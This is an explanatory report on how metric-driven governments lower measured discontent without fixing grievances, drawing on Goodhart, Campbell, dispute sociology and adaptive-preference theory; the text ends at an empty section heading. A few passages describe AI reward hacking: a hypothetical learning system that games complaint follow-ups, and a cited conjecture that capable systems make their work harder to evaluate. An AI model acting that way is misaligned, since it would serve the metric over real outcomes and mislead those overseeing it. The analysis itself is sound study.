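# Pacifying discontent instead of redressing grievances when governments are run by metrics

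## What governments count when they measure discontent

Governments measure public discontent to find out what is going wrong and, often, to judge the officials in charge. They may use the number of protests or petitions, or the share of residents who say they are dissatisfied. These figures fall when officials fix the problems people complain about, but they can also fall while the problems remain, so a government that rewards officials for lower figures may not know whether they fixed anything.

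In a hypothetical city, the water office logs 240 complaints a month from one district where the pipes keep bursting. The mayor wants the number halved within the year. The office shuts its telephone line and takes complaints only through a web form, and by December it logs 120 a month, though nobody has repaired the pipes.

### From a grievance to a figure

A grievance is a harm or unfairness in someone's situation that they have reason to complain of, or would have if they were informed. A household that drinks contaminated water without knowing it has a grievance. Discontent is felt dissatisfaction, which a grievance may or may not produce. Some discontented people express it by complaining, marching or moving away, but many don't. Measured discontent is the figure the government sees after a clerk or a piece of software has recorded some of what people expressed.

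A little arithmetic shows why the steps matter. Suppose that 1,000 households in the district have no reliable water, that 60 per cent of them are angry about it, that half of the angry ones complain once a month, and that the office records 80 per cent of the complaints:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 240

The web form cuts the share who complain from a half to a quarter, which lowers the product to 120. Repairing the pipes of 500 households would also have lowered it to 120, so the mayor cannot tell from the figure alone which of the two happened in December.

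Redress removes the cause of a grievance or compensates for it, while pacification reduces the feeling, expression or recording of discontent and leaves the grievance in place. The word "pacification" has a military history, but here it also covers administrative tools such as web forms. An office can do both at once, for example by repairing some residents' pipes and discouraging others from complaining about theirs. Calming people is not always pacification. If residents are angry because they wrongly believe their well is poisoned, an honest test result lowers their anger, and no grievance remains.

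### The main measures

Each of the usual measures catches discontent at a different step, and so each has its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protest counts | Anger strong and organised enough to bring people into the street | People who are scattered, frightened or resigned; the size of the crowd, if the count is of events |
| Petitions | Specific demands, often with the remedy that people want | Anyone who distrusts the office or fears putting a name on a list |
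| Complaint volume | Problems that people noticed, thought worth reporting and managed to report | Silent sufferers; the difference between ten problems and one problem reported ten times |
| Completion rate | Whether the office formally answered | Whether the cause has gone |
| Satisfaction rate | How complainants judge the response | People who never complained, or who did not answer the follow-up |
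| Opinion surveys | The views of people who never complain, if the sample is good | Guarded answers, harms that respondents don't know about, questions that nobody asked |
| Online sentiment | Quick shifts of mood among people who post | People who are offline or careful; sarcasm, deleted posts and automated accounts |
| Wellbeing scores | How people rate their lives as a whole | Which grievance lies behind a low score, and harms to which people have grown used |

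Complaint figures tend to be the most plentiful data cities have on discontent, but both rises and falls are hard to interpret. In Nagpur, India, elected councillors returned to the municipal corporation in February 2026 after three years of rule by an administrator. Complaints then ran more than 43 per cent above the 16,362 of early 2025, The Hitavada reported in *Corporators return, so do public grievances* (2026). Drains and roads may have got worse, or residents may have decided that complaining was worth the trouble once they had a councillor to complain to, in which case the rise is good news.

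Chicago's 311 non-emergency line takes more than two million requests a year. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) found that residents commonly believe, wrongly, that entering a complaint again moves it up the queue. These repeats flood the departments. Other residents told the auditors that unexplained closures had put them off using the service. Frustration can therefore raise or lower the number of requests, so the total doesn't necessarily track the number of potholes.

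A completion rate is the share of complaints that an office has formally answered, and a resolution rate is the share whose cause it has dealt with. Governments often publish completion rates as though they were resolution rates. The Chicago auditors describe a pothole request that the public website showed as completed, although the city's transport staff had left the hole unfilled because of road construction. The staff had recorded the reason in an internal system that the complainant could not read. The auditors drew on about a hundred pieces of feedback from residents who chose to respond and on interviews with staff at five ward offices, so they document the problem without measuring how common it is.

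New York City investigators found that the police closed nearly a quarter of 311 complaints about parking permits within 20 minutes and took no official action on half of them, according to Gothamist's *NYPD routinely ignores parking permit abuse, NYC watchdog finds* (2024). A quick closure proves little by itself, since a patrol car may have been nearby. A study by Arnav and Ensari provides better evidence because it compared police records with street camera footage. It found a high rate of complaints that the police had closed while the illegal parking was still going on, Streetsblog (2024) reported.

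Surveying complainants avoids relying on officials' own accounts, but the answers also need careful interpretation. Streetsblog (2025) reports that among New Yorkers who had used 311, 47 per cent were satisfied with the Department of Transportation overall, but seven in ten were satisfied with its handling of badly parked or abandoned e-scooters. An overall rate like this would rise if more people reported scooters and fewer reported harder problems, even if the department handled both exactly as before. The article also notes that some complainants had reported harassment by police officers for complaining, which city investigators confirmed. Someone who stops complaining after that is no longer included in either the complaint count or the satisfaction rate.

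Governments can also measure the problem itself, such as how much water a city loses. GroundUp's *Joburg watches R10-billion flow down the drain* reports a finding by South Africa's Auditor-General that Johannesburg has lost more than 45 per cent of its water in recent years, against a norm of 30 per cent. Changing a complaints form could not improve that number. But someone still has to report it honestly, and the Auditor-General also found the water company's performance reports so weak that it was difficult to verify what the company had achieved.

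### Learning from a measure and rewarding it

An engineer can map the complaints in a city's log to learn where the network is failing, and each extra complaint helps. But once officials are rewarded or penalized for the number of complaints, that number has become a target, and each extra complaint counts against them.

Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, ranks its city governments on how they handle complaints to the chief minister's helpline. Free Press Journal's *MP News* (2025) reported that Bhopal came last of 16 in October 2025, with a weighted score of 86.38. In 2023 Jabalpur came first with 97.99 per cent. Its commissioner credited resolving a majority of the complaints, which he put at about 58 per cent of 2,497, according to The Hitavada's *JMC tops in State in CM Helpline ranking* (2023). A resident who read the score as the share of problems solved would have greatly overestimated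 how many were solved.

Events in Indore, in the same state, suggest that keeping complaint figures free of rewards is not enough for governments to learn from them. Around the turn of 2026, sewage leaked into the drinking water of Bhagirathpura, a low-income neighbourhood. ThePrint's *Odour from taps, flood of complaints* (2026) found in official records that the mayor's helpline had registered 1,219 complaints about the city's water supply in 25 days, and that Bhagirathpura was a prominent source of them. Municipal officials said they had at first treated the complaints as routine remarks on water quality. Lawyers who inspected the unpublished report of a judicial inquiry said it attributed 24 of 36 deaths to the water, according to The New Indian Express's *Indore water contamination* (2026). A month later, Free Press Journal's *Indore's Bhagirathpura Water Tragedy* (2026) gave the count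 as 22 of 35, and described the links only as possible.

In Indore the record existed, but nobody with the power to act had enough reason to read it. Pressure on officials can supply that reason, which is the case for targets, but its effects depend on what the target counts. Petitioners told the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2026) that the city had approved a new pipeline in 2022 and that its officers had not released the money. A district could rise in the state's ranking for resolving helpline complaints without laying any pipe. In February 2026 the district's chief administrator told his staff that Indore now stood fifth in that ranking and should aim for first, as Free Press Journal's *Indore News* (2026) reported.

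Two English water companies misreported customer service data to Ofwat, the industry regulator, which let companies raise their prices if they met its service targets and threatened fines if they missed them. Southern Water sent in false data and gained from it at two price reviews, Ofwat's chief executive said in The Independent's *Record £20.3m fine imposed on Southern Water*. Severn Trent misstated, among other things, how many customers had received no reply to their complaints, according to The Independent's *Water firm faces £35.8m fine*. In a separate case, it said it would plead guilty to offences over the leakage figures it had given Ofwat, so comparing its complaint data with its leakage data would not have been a reliable check on either.

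### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the 1970s, when he was an economist at the Bank of England. Central banks had set monetary targets based on statistical relationships between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and those relationships then broke down. Goodhart (2018) recalls that the shocks of 1973 and 1974 would have explained some of this, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he jokingly proposed a law that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites similar evidence from a 1985 study of several developed economies. In each country, the measure of money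 that policy targeted behaved differently from the measures it did not target.

People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure tends to lose its link to what it stood for once it becomes a target. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached much the same view by studying social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in 1974. Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, were paid for raising pupils' scores on an achievement test, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

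The second half of Campbell's law goes beyond Goodhart's remark because it covers damage to the work as well as to the measure. The Texarkana scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and the lessons also got worse. A complaint target can likewise deprive the mayor of a source of information and lead clerks who might have been chasing repairs to spend the day closing files. Nai Dunia's *छत्तीसगढ़ में शिकायतों का घाव हरा-भरा* (2026) reported that the urban administration department of Chhattisgarh, another Indian state, had reprimanded its officials in October 2026 for closing helpline complaints without solving them.

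*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that go by the name Goodhart's law. In one, which the paper calls metric manipulation, someone sets the metric directly without changing the true goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Failing to record a complaint is a pure case of this, since it lowers the count of complaints without addressing the grievance.

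### Optimizers, and why nobody need mean harm

An optimizer is any person, office or AI system that searches for the actions that most improve its target. An official who shuts a telephone line to halve the complaints is an optimizer. A bureaucracy is also one if its forty branches handle complaints differently, the ministry promotes the managers with the best numbers, and the other managers copy them. A learning system, meaning software that adjusts its own behaviour to raise a score, searches in the same way but much faster. It might try thousands of replies to angry residents and keep whichever ones the fewest people follow up, regardless of whether those replies solved the problem or wore the residents out.

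Southern Water meant to deceive, but much of the trouble is unintentional. In Pune, residents alleged that the city was closing complaints without acting on them. Bhagat reported in *Pune* that the head of the city's information technology department denied that staff did this on purpose and blamed some of the lapses on census work, which had taken away people who would have checked. He had an interest in saying so, but his account is believable. Chicago's building inspectors and animal control staff close duplicate complaints as "no cause" because the software has no "duplicate" option.

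Even honestly reported complaint figures can differ from the level of grievance. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case is a metric equal to the goal plus random noise. Suppose that each district's complaint figure is its true level of grievance plus luck, that luck varies between districts as much as grievance does, and that both follow a normal distribution. A district whose figure is 40 below average will, on average, have a level of grievance only 20 below average. A ministry that copies the methods of the districts with the lowest figures is therefore choosing those districts partly for their luck. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every imperfect metric has this problem.

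Intent matters a great deal in deciding whom to punish, but it matters less to a household with a dry tap or an auditor checking whether the tap is still dry. If the water office's December return shows 120 complaints, down from 240, the auditor would want to know why. That means checking the state of the pipes, what residents now know and feel, how hard it has become for them to complain, and what the clerks write down when they do.

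## Ways a discontent figure can fall, and what each costs

A longer version of the earlier multiplication separates the ways in which the water office's figure could have dropped. It is an illustration, and its numbers below are invented:

recorded complaints = people harmed × share who see a wrong × share who blame the government × share who speak up × share recorded

Each share is a share of the people left over from the step before.

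### Naming, blaming and claiming

The three middle steps, naming, blaming and claiming, come from a paper in the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981). People name an injury when they come to see an experience as harmful, blame someone when they decide that someone was at fault and that something might be done about it, and make a claim when they ask whoever they blame for a remedy. One of the paper's examples is the shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease only when they began to treat this as a problem. Felstiner and colleagues use "grievance" only for an injury that someone has already blamed on somebody. As this report uses the word, the workers had a grievance as soon as the dust harmed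 them.

Most injured people never complain to whoever was responsible, according to Felstiner and colleagues. They don't notice the injury, they blame themselves, or they tell only their friends. A failure to notice can be "externally manipulated", for instance if the people responsible for a nuclear test control what those living downwind learn about radiation.

The share of people with a problem who speak up depends heavily on the problem. Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, collected earlier studies in which it ranged from 33 per cent for consumer problems in 34 cities to 87 per cent for car accidents in New York City. The studies defined their terms differently, so the range is rough. Still, if a city gets as many complaints about buses as about water, the two may not cause equal harm.

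The terms are hard to fill in for a real service such as England's National Health Service (NHS). Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* (2025) reports polls in which 24 per cent of adults said they had received poor care in the past year. Of those, 56 per cent took no action and 9 per cent complained formally. Among those who did not complain, 34 per cent believed the NHS would not use their complaint to improve anything. The share complaining formally had been 39 per cent in 2014, according to the trade journal HSJ. Yet written complaints rose by 24 per cent over about the same period, to 256,777, according to Healthwatch England's *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025).

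If all these figures were right and measured the same thing, the number of people receiving poor care would have risen more than fivefold, which is hard to believe. The polls also imply that England's roughly 46 million adults make about a million formal complaints a year, around four times the official count. Some respondents may have counted a spoken complaint or misremembered when they complained. Others may have made complaints that nobody recorded, but it's impossible to tell how many from the published figures.

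### Five ways to halve the count

Suppose that old pipes have made the water unsafe for 10,000 people in the hypothetical city. Six in ten notice that something is wrong, half of those blame the city, a fifth of those complain, and the office records nine complaints in ten:

10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 540

Halving any one of the five factors brings the count down to 270. If the city halves the first, 5,000 of the 10,000 people get safe water, but halving any of the others leaves everyone's water unchanged. The costs in this table are invented, but the last column follows from the arithmetic.

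| Factor | A way to halve it | Cost | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Replace half the bad pipes | 10 million | 5,000 people get safe water |
| Share who see a wrong | Fill the city's channels with other news | 1 million | 3,000 people fail to notice |
| Share who blame the government | Run a campaign blaming landlords' water tanks | 500,000 | 1,500 people blame someone else |
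| Share who speak up | Add an identity check to the complaints form | 100,000 | 300 people give up |
| Share recorded | Reclassify half the complaints as "enquiries" | Almost nothing | 270 entries move to another list |

The last column gives a reason to expect the later routes to take less effort in real cities too. Fewer people remain at each step, so an official who acts late in the chain has fewer people to affect.

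Distraction reduces the share of people who see a wrong. Persuasion can do the same, or it can change whom they blame. Discouragement reduces the share who speak up. So does co-optation, which gives critics posts, access or benefits so that they stop opposing, without conceding what they asked for. For example, a residents' leader given a paid seat on the water board may stop collecting signatures. Non-recording reduces the share of complaints that are counted. Officials in China have used several of these methods against petitioners.

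One conversation can affect several factors at once. Felstiner and colleagues describe Stewart Macaulay's research on lawyers who "cool out" consumers with small claims by persuading them that the problem isn't serious, that nothing can remedy it, or that it isn't worth pursuing. The first argument undoes naming, the second undoes blaming, and the third prevents a claim.

### Why an optimizer takes the cheapest cut

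Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

ln(recorded complaints) = ln(people harmed) + ln(share who see a wrong) + ln(share who blame) + ln(share who speak up) + ln(share recorded)

Halving any factor subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, from the total, however large the factor was. An optimizer that aims only to lower the count will therefore make each proportional cut by the cheapest route, switching when the next cut would cost less on another. A mayor who wanted to cut the count to an eighth could reclassify complaints, add the identity check and run the campaign for about 600,000 in all. The count would fall to 68 without any improvement in the water. Replacing half the pipes would cost nearly seventeen times as much and reduce the count only to 270.

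The result depends on how hard faking is compared with fixing, and faking isn't necessarily easier. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), a mathematical study of people who must pass a series of tests, makes the "common assumption" that it is. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) lets the difficulty of each vary. In its model, people improve when improvement is easy and manipulate their results when improvement is hard. Those close to the pass mark choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. If officials behave in the same way, a ministry should look hardest at the cities that only just met their targets.

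Three changes would favour repairs: cheaper repairs, recording by someone outside the water office, and protection for people who complain. In the example, the last two prevent reclassification and the identity check, but they are not enough because the campaign against landlords still costs a twentieth as much as the pipes. Repairs become the cheaper option only if they cost less than 500,000, or if something makes the campaign more expensive, such as a newspaper that publishes independent water tests.

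If the city had to repeat the campaign every year, it would spend 10 million over twenty years, and new pipes might last longer than that. But a mayor who expects to leave in three years has little reason to consider costs after that. The mayor might worry more about being caught falsifying records, which would put their own career at risk, than about the cost of pipes, which the city pays.

On outside recording, Manheim (2020) advises designers of a measure in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* to ask who can change the data and to imagine how people would game it. Manheim also suggests keeping some measures secret or choosing them at random. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) are more doubtful about secrecy in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, because people can infer the rules from the decisions and insiders learn them first.

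Their own approach is to combine measures. Suppose a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds 2 units to each result, an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 units to the homework alone. To match one hour of study, a student has to spend 40 minutes cheating and 40 minutes copying, or 80 minutes in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighting of the two grades then makes studying the student's best choice. If cheating and copying could match an hour of study in less than an hour, no grading scheme that rewards higher results could make studying the best choice.

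A ministry could likewise judge the city on both complaints and water samples, because new pipes improve both. But at the invented prices, an identity check that costs 100,000 lowers complaints as much as the repairs do, so the scheme would work only if faking an equal improvement in the samples cost at least 9.9 million. A second measure therefore helps if it is very hard to fake, and a satisfaction survey run by the city itself would add little.

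### Types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures of targets into four types, and complaint figures can fail in all four ways. The first is regressional failure, in which the lowest districts' figures are partly due to luck. The second, extremal failure, occurs when a measure moves outside the range in which it worked. Among ordinary districts, fewer complaints may well go with better water, but people in a district with no complaints at all may be afraid. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for.

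Causal effects arise when someone acts on the system that produces the number, and they come in three forms. Reclassifying complaints is metric manipulation. Changing any of the three middle shares is what Manheim and Garrabrant call intermediary intervention, because those shares lie between the harm and the count. In their simplest version, this intervention completely breaks the link between goal and measure, but here that would happen only if a share fell to zero. If every district added the same identity check and lost half its complaints, the ministry could still compare districts, but comparing this year with last year would be misleading.

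The third causal form is acting on a shared cause, which can be benign. Suppose competent managers maintain the pipes well and run polite complaints desks, and the ministry appoints competent managers everywhere. Service improves, but the remaining differences in complaints become a less reliable guide to the state of the pipes.

Adversarial effects need a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" among them, named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a ministry rewarded offices for the number of complaints they resolved, the offices might invite trivial complaints in order to resolve them.

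How much damage a target does depends partly on how extreme the errors are. The earlier example of lucky districts assumed that luck followed a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which concerns AI training, describes what happens when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Pushing the measure further eventually stops bringing more of what people wanted (the "weak" case) or starts bringing less of it (the "strong" case). The strong case could plausibly apply to complaint figures, since a few districts that silence almost everyone would report lower numbers than any honest district could, and a ministry that copied the best performers would be copying those districts.

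### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Targets also change how people divide their working time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only part of the job. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works. They assume that the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, that an hour spent on speed takes the same effort as an hour spent on care, and that the job is worthless without care.

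On a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to favor either punctuality or care, and will split the hours between them as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns more than an hour spent on care. The contractor stops taking care, and the job loses its value. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable. A clerk paid a bonus for each closed file likewise has a reason to neglect finding out why a pipe burst, since nobody can easily measure that work.

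The assumptions are strong, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general result. If the second task can't be measured at all but still gets some effort, the best reward for the first is positive or negative according to the sign of

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome effort on one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete for the worker's attention, which weakens the case for a reward, and negative if doing one makes the other easier, which strengthens it. For example, a clerk who has to visit a burst pipe before closing the file might learn the cause during the visit, so a reward for closing files after a visit would do less harm.

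They also recommend separating tasks by how easy they are to measure. The city could pay repair crews partly by results and complaints clerks a flat wage, so that the clerks would have no financial reason to lose a complaint.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask result to AI systems. It proves that a system trained on an incomplete evaluation puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. In its model, if the evaluation accounts for 80 per cent of what drives the system, an unmeasured quality gets only a fifth of its true weight. An AI system that handled complaints and was rewarded for closing them quickly would have the clerk's problem. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that systems above some capability level would also make their work harder to evaluate.

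### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The examples so far change one factor at a time, but in practice a change in one often changes another. Rachel Power of the Patients Association told The Independent that a complex complaints process after poor care "can compound the harm". Suppose that the identity check halves the share who speak up, but offends residents enough to raise the share who blame the city from 50 to 75 per cent. The count then falls from 540 to 405, instead of to 270. If the city later dropped the check and people spoke up as freely as before, the count would rise to 810, even though the pipes had not changed.

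Redress can raise the number of complaints for similar reasons. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman who told Chicago television viewers how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories. If the city spent 10 million replacing half its bad pipes, and seeing the work crews made the remaining sufferers twice as likely to complain, the office would still record 540 complaints, and a mayor judged on that figure would get no credit for the work.

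The multiplication also leaves out complaints from people who have suffered no harm, such as residents who wrongly believe their well is poisoned. If they added 200 complaints, an honest test result would remove those and leave the other 540. Even the campaign about landlords' tanks would be legitimate if the tanks were the cause, since tenants would then complain to someone who could clean them. The legitimacy of a message depends on whether it is true and whether residents can check it.

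An identity check is harder to judge, because it may be an honest attempt to stop people from filing the same complaint five times. The city could assess its effect by comparing the complaints that disappeared with maintenance records. If most were repeats, the check has made the count more accurate. If they came from streets where the pipes are still bad and nobody else has complained, it has kept people with a grievance from being heard.

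## What counts as redress when people say they are content

A district where nobody wants to complain is harder to judge than one where an identity check silences people who do. Suppose 1,000 households in the hypothetical city have running water for only two hours a day and have to boil it. The city could repair the supply, but instead it falsely tells residents that the ground is too unstable for new pipes, and for two years its schools and festivals praise the district for its thrift. A research firm then runs an anonymous survey, and 900 of the households sincerely say they are content with their water. Their children still miss school with stomach illness, and someone in each household still gets up at five to fill the buckets.

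An auditor can't tell from the survey alone whether the city owes these households anything. That depends on what makes a life go well, and the auditor needs a view on that question before reading the figures.

Real people have been content in worse conditions. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A ministry that measured success by how little discontent it found would have counted the programme as a failure. Nussbaum spoke to the women after the programme had reached them, so the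 account of their earlier feelings depends on memory. They may also have been content without anyone pacifying them, since they had never known any other way to live.

### The case for believing them

On the satisfaction view of welfare, a person's life goes as well as it feels to them. The economist A. C. Pigou wrote that "the elements of welfare are states of consciousness and, perhaps, their relations". Amartya Sen quotes this line in *The Standard of Living* (1985) and disputes it. Governments that set national happiness targets rely on an idea similar to Pigou's.

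The satisfaction view has a lot in its favor. If something makes no difference to how anyone's life feels, it is hard to say who has lost by it. An official who tells a contented family that it is badly off claims to know what is good for the family better than the family does, which is paternalistic even if the official means well. Nussbaum rejects the satisfaction view but grants that it comes from respect for people and their choices.

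Making people aware of a wrong can also hurt them. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife writes about how filthy the women's quarters are in her husband's house. A doctor had assumed the women there were in constant pain, but the wife says he was mistaken, because people with little self-regard don't find neglect unjust. If a woman can't change the rules she lives under, noticing the injustice makes her suffer pointlessly.

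Someone who holds this view still doesn't have to trust the city's survey, because stomach cramps and getting up at five are experiences too. An observer who recorded how residents felt during the day might find a lot of misery that their answers about the water left out.

Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that nothing else is. He imagines someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied, and he finds it impossible to believe that this person is doing well just because of feeling satisfied. He also points out that economists have used "utility" for two different measures, one of how satisfied people are and one of which goods they would rather have. The two can move in opposite directions, as these invented scores out of ten show:

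| | Satisfaction with two hours of water | Satisfaction with four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before an awareness programme | 6 | 8 |
| After it | 3 | 5 |

A household's satisfaction fell from 6 to 5, although its supply rose from two hours before the programme to four hours after it. The household prefers four hours to two at both dates, so it is better off by its own ranking. A pacification campaign could do the reverse, cutting supply from four hours to two while raising satisfaction from 5 to 6.

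Someone who wants to rely on the residents' own judgment could therefore ask them what they would choose instead of how satisfied they are. This would identify people who have learned to be happy without running water but would still like to have it. It would miss people who have also stopped wanting it.

### How wants shrink

Sen writes that the downtrodden "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people desire easily. They may value something as much as anyone else does but not let themselves want it, because they expect to be disappointed.

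Jon Elster, a social theorist, analysed one way this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Such a preference is adaptive, meaning that it has narrowed to what the person can get. In Elster's account, this happens without the person noticing. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people see the limits on what they can have and deliberately change their wants to fit, as when a runner with a ruined knee takes up swimming and works at enjoying it.

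Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never quite explains what is wrong with adaptation. It can't be wrong just because it is unconscious, since nobody consciously decides to feel hungry. Asking whether people approve of their own wants isn't enough either. Colburn borrows an example of a woman brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Her approval of obedience may itself be a product of her upbringing.

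His own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that what really explains the attitude would stop explaining it if the person knew about it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Likewise, residents who found out that the city had made up the claim about unstable ground could no longer accept two hours of water for that reason. They might still accept it for another reason, such as a dislike of roadworks, but their attitude would then have a different explanation.

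Elster did not count wants as adaptive if someone else deliberately implanted them, so a campaign that taught residents to be proud of their thrift would be a separate problem. The lie about the ground fits his account because it makes the better option look impossible, and the residents then talk themselves out of wanting it.

What people say about other things may show signs that their contentment is sour grapes. Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves people with coherent preferences and that sour grapes does not. A resident who calls two hours of running water ample but envies her sister's flat because the taps there always run would be worth talking to again.

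Much adaptation is harmless or even wise. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who want to be basketball stars give up the idea when they stop growing. These changes have the same structure as the fox's, and she thinks people are often better off for them. Ingrid Robeyns points out in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster's concept covers only how a preference forms. Explaining why giving up on opera differs from giving up on clean water also requires an account of what people are entitled to.

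Sen's answer starts from functionings, his term for the living conditions a person achieves, such as being well nourished. Capabilities are the abilities to achieve those conditions. Nussbaum goes further and lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment, which she thinks every government should secure for its citizens. The list is less paternalistic than it sounds because it concerns what people are able to do. The city would have to make safe water available but wouldn't have to make anyone drink it, though it would still be spending money that residents might prefer to spend on something else.

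It also matters who ruled out repairs. If the ground really were unstable, it would be sensible for residents to learn to live well on two hours of water a day, and the city might owe the district water tankers or compensation instead of pipes. But a government that can repair the pipes should not recommend that residents accept the shortage.

### Grievances that people never come to feel

Political scientists once studied power mainly by seeing who won open disputes. Critics added the power to keep complaints off the agenda. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), proposed a third dimension, in which the powerful shape people's beliefs and wants so that people accept their place and never object. The council that votes down new pipes uses the first kind of power, the council that never schedules the vote uses the second, and the campaign about thrift is an example of the third.

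Lukes's main example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago took action in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, and had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party. According to Crenson, U.S. Steel hardly needed to intervene, because its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up. One campaigner recalled that its executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and do nothing. Interviews with political leaders in 51 cities also suggested that air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power.

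Lukes argues that anyone who says power has suppressed a want must show what people would otherwise have wanted and how the powerful kept them from wanting it. The comparison with East Chicago helps show what Gary's residents would have wanted. But Lukes assumes that they could have had clean air without losing their jobs, and in a one-company town they may well have feared otherwise. The study is also better evidence of silence than of contentment, since some people in Gary did campaign. Lukes places it on the borderline between the second and third dimensions of power.

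The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that it was inappropriate for outsiders to pick out things that did not happen and call them important when the residents did not consider them important. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people fail to act on their supposed interests, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory of their interests is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

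Lukes replies that indirect evidence can help. Researchers can watch what people do when control loosens, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when a way out appears. For example, Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the Indian caste system, converted in large numbers at various times to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. These conversions count against the view, often held by outsiders, that the caste system rested on genuine consensus. Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive.

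### Who decides that a want has shrunk

The conversions also fit a simpler explanation, that the converts had never believed in their low status. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and other kinds of domination, argued that subordinate people pretend to consent in order to survive, but voice their dissent out of sight (summarised in Lukes 2012). Nussbaum likewise notes that women in oppressive surroundings often say something very different to people they trust from what they say in front of their oppressors.

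Sen's figures on self-reported health fit both readings. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta. Nussbaum reports that 45.6 per cent of widowers called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen took this as quiet acceptance of deprivation. But a widow who depended on her relatives might have had good reason not to complain to a visitor. An auditor needs to know which explanation is right, because people hiding their anger need protection, while people who feel none may need information.

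Acceptance can also be a realistic judgment. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. Nussbaum treats her attitude as adaptive, and Jayamma does not seem to have thought she was being wronged. But another woman at the same kiln could have behaved the same way while knowing that her treatment was unjust and expecting to lose her job if she protested. Her acceptance would then mostly reflect her limited options rather than her values.

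Serene Khader (2017) reports in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory* that postcolonial feminists have accused Western feminists of treating other women as "dupes of patriarchy". In her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that deprivation can distort people's values, but that those people still have a claim to help design any response to it. She thinks public institutions should promote their flourishing through deliberation with them. The book concerns poor and oppressed women in the global South, though its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that her arguments should apply equally to other deprived groups.

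Her condition matters because officials could easily abuse the idea of adaptive preferences. A mayor could tell protesters that their demands came from agitators, just as an auditor could tell contented residents that their contentment came from propaganda. Privileged people adapt too. Nussbaum remarks that they get used to being pampered and may feel unusually discontented when it stops. An auditor who discounts contentment in poor districts should therefore be equally ready to discount loud complaints from rich ones.

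### Three standards applied to one district

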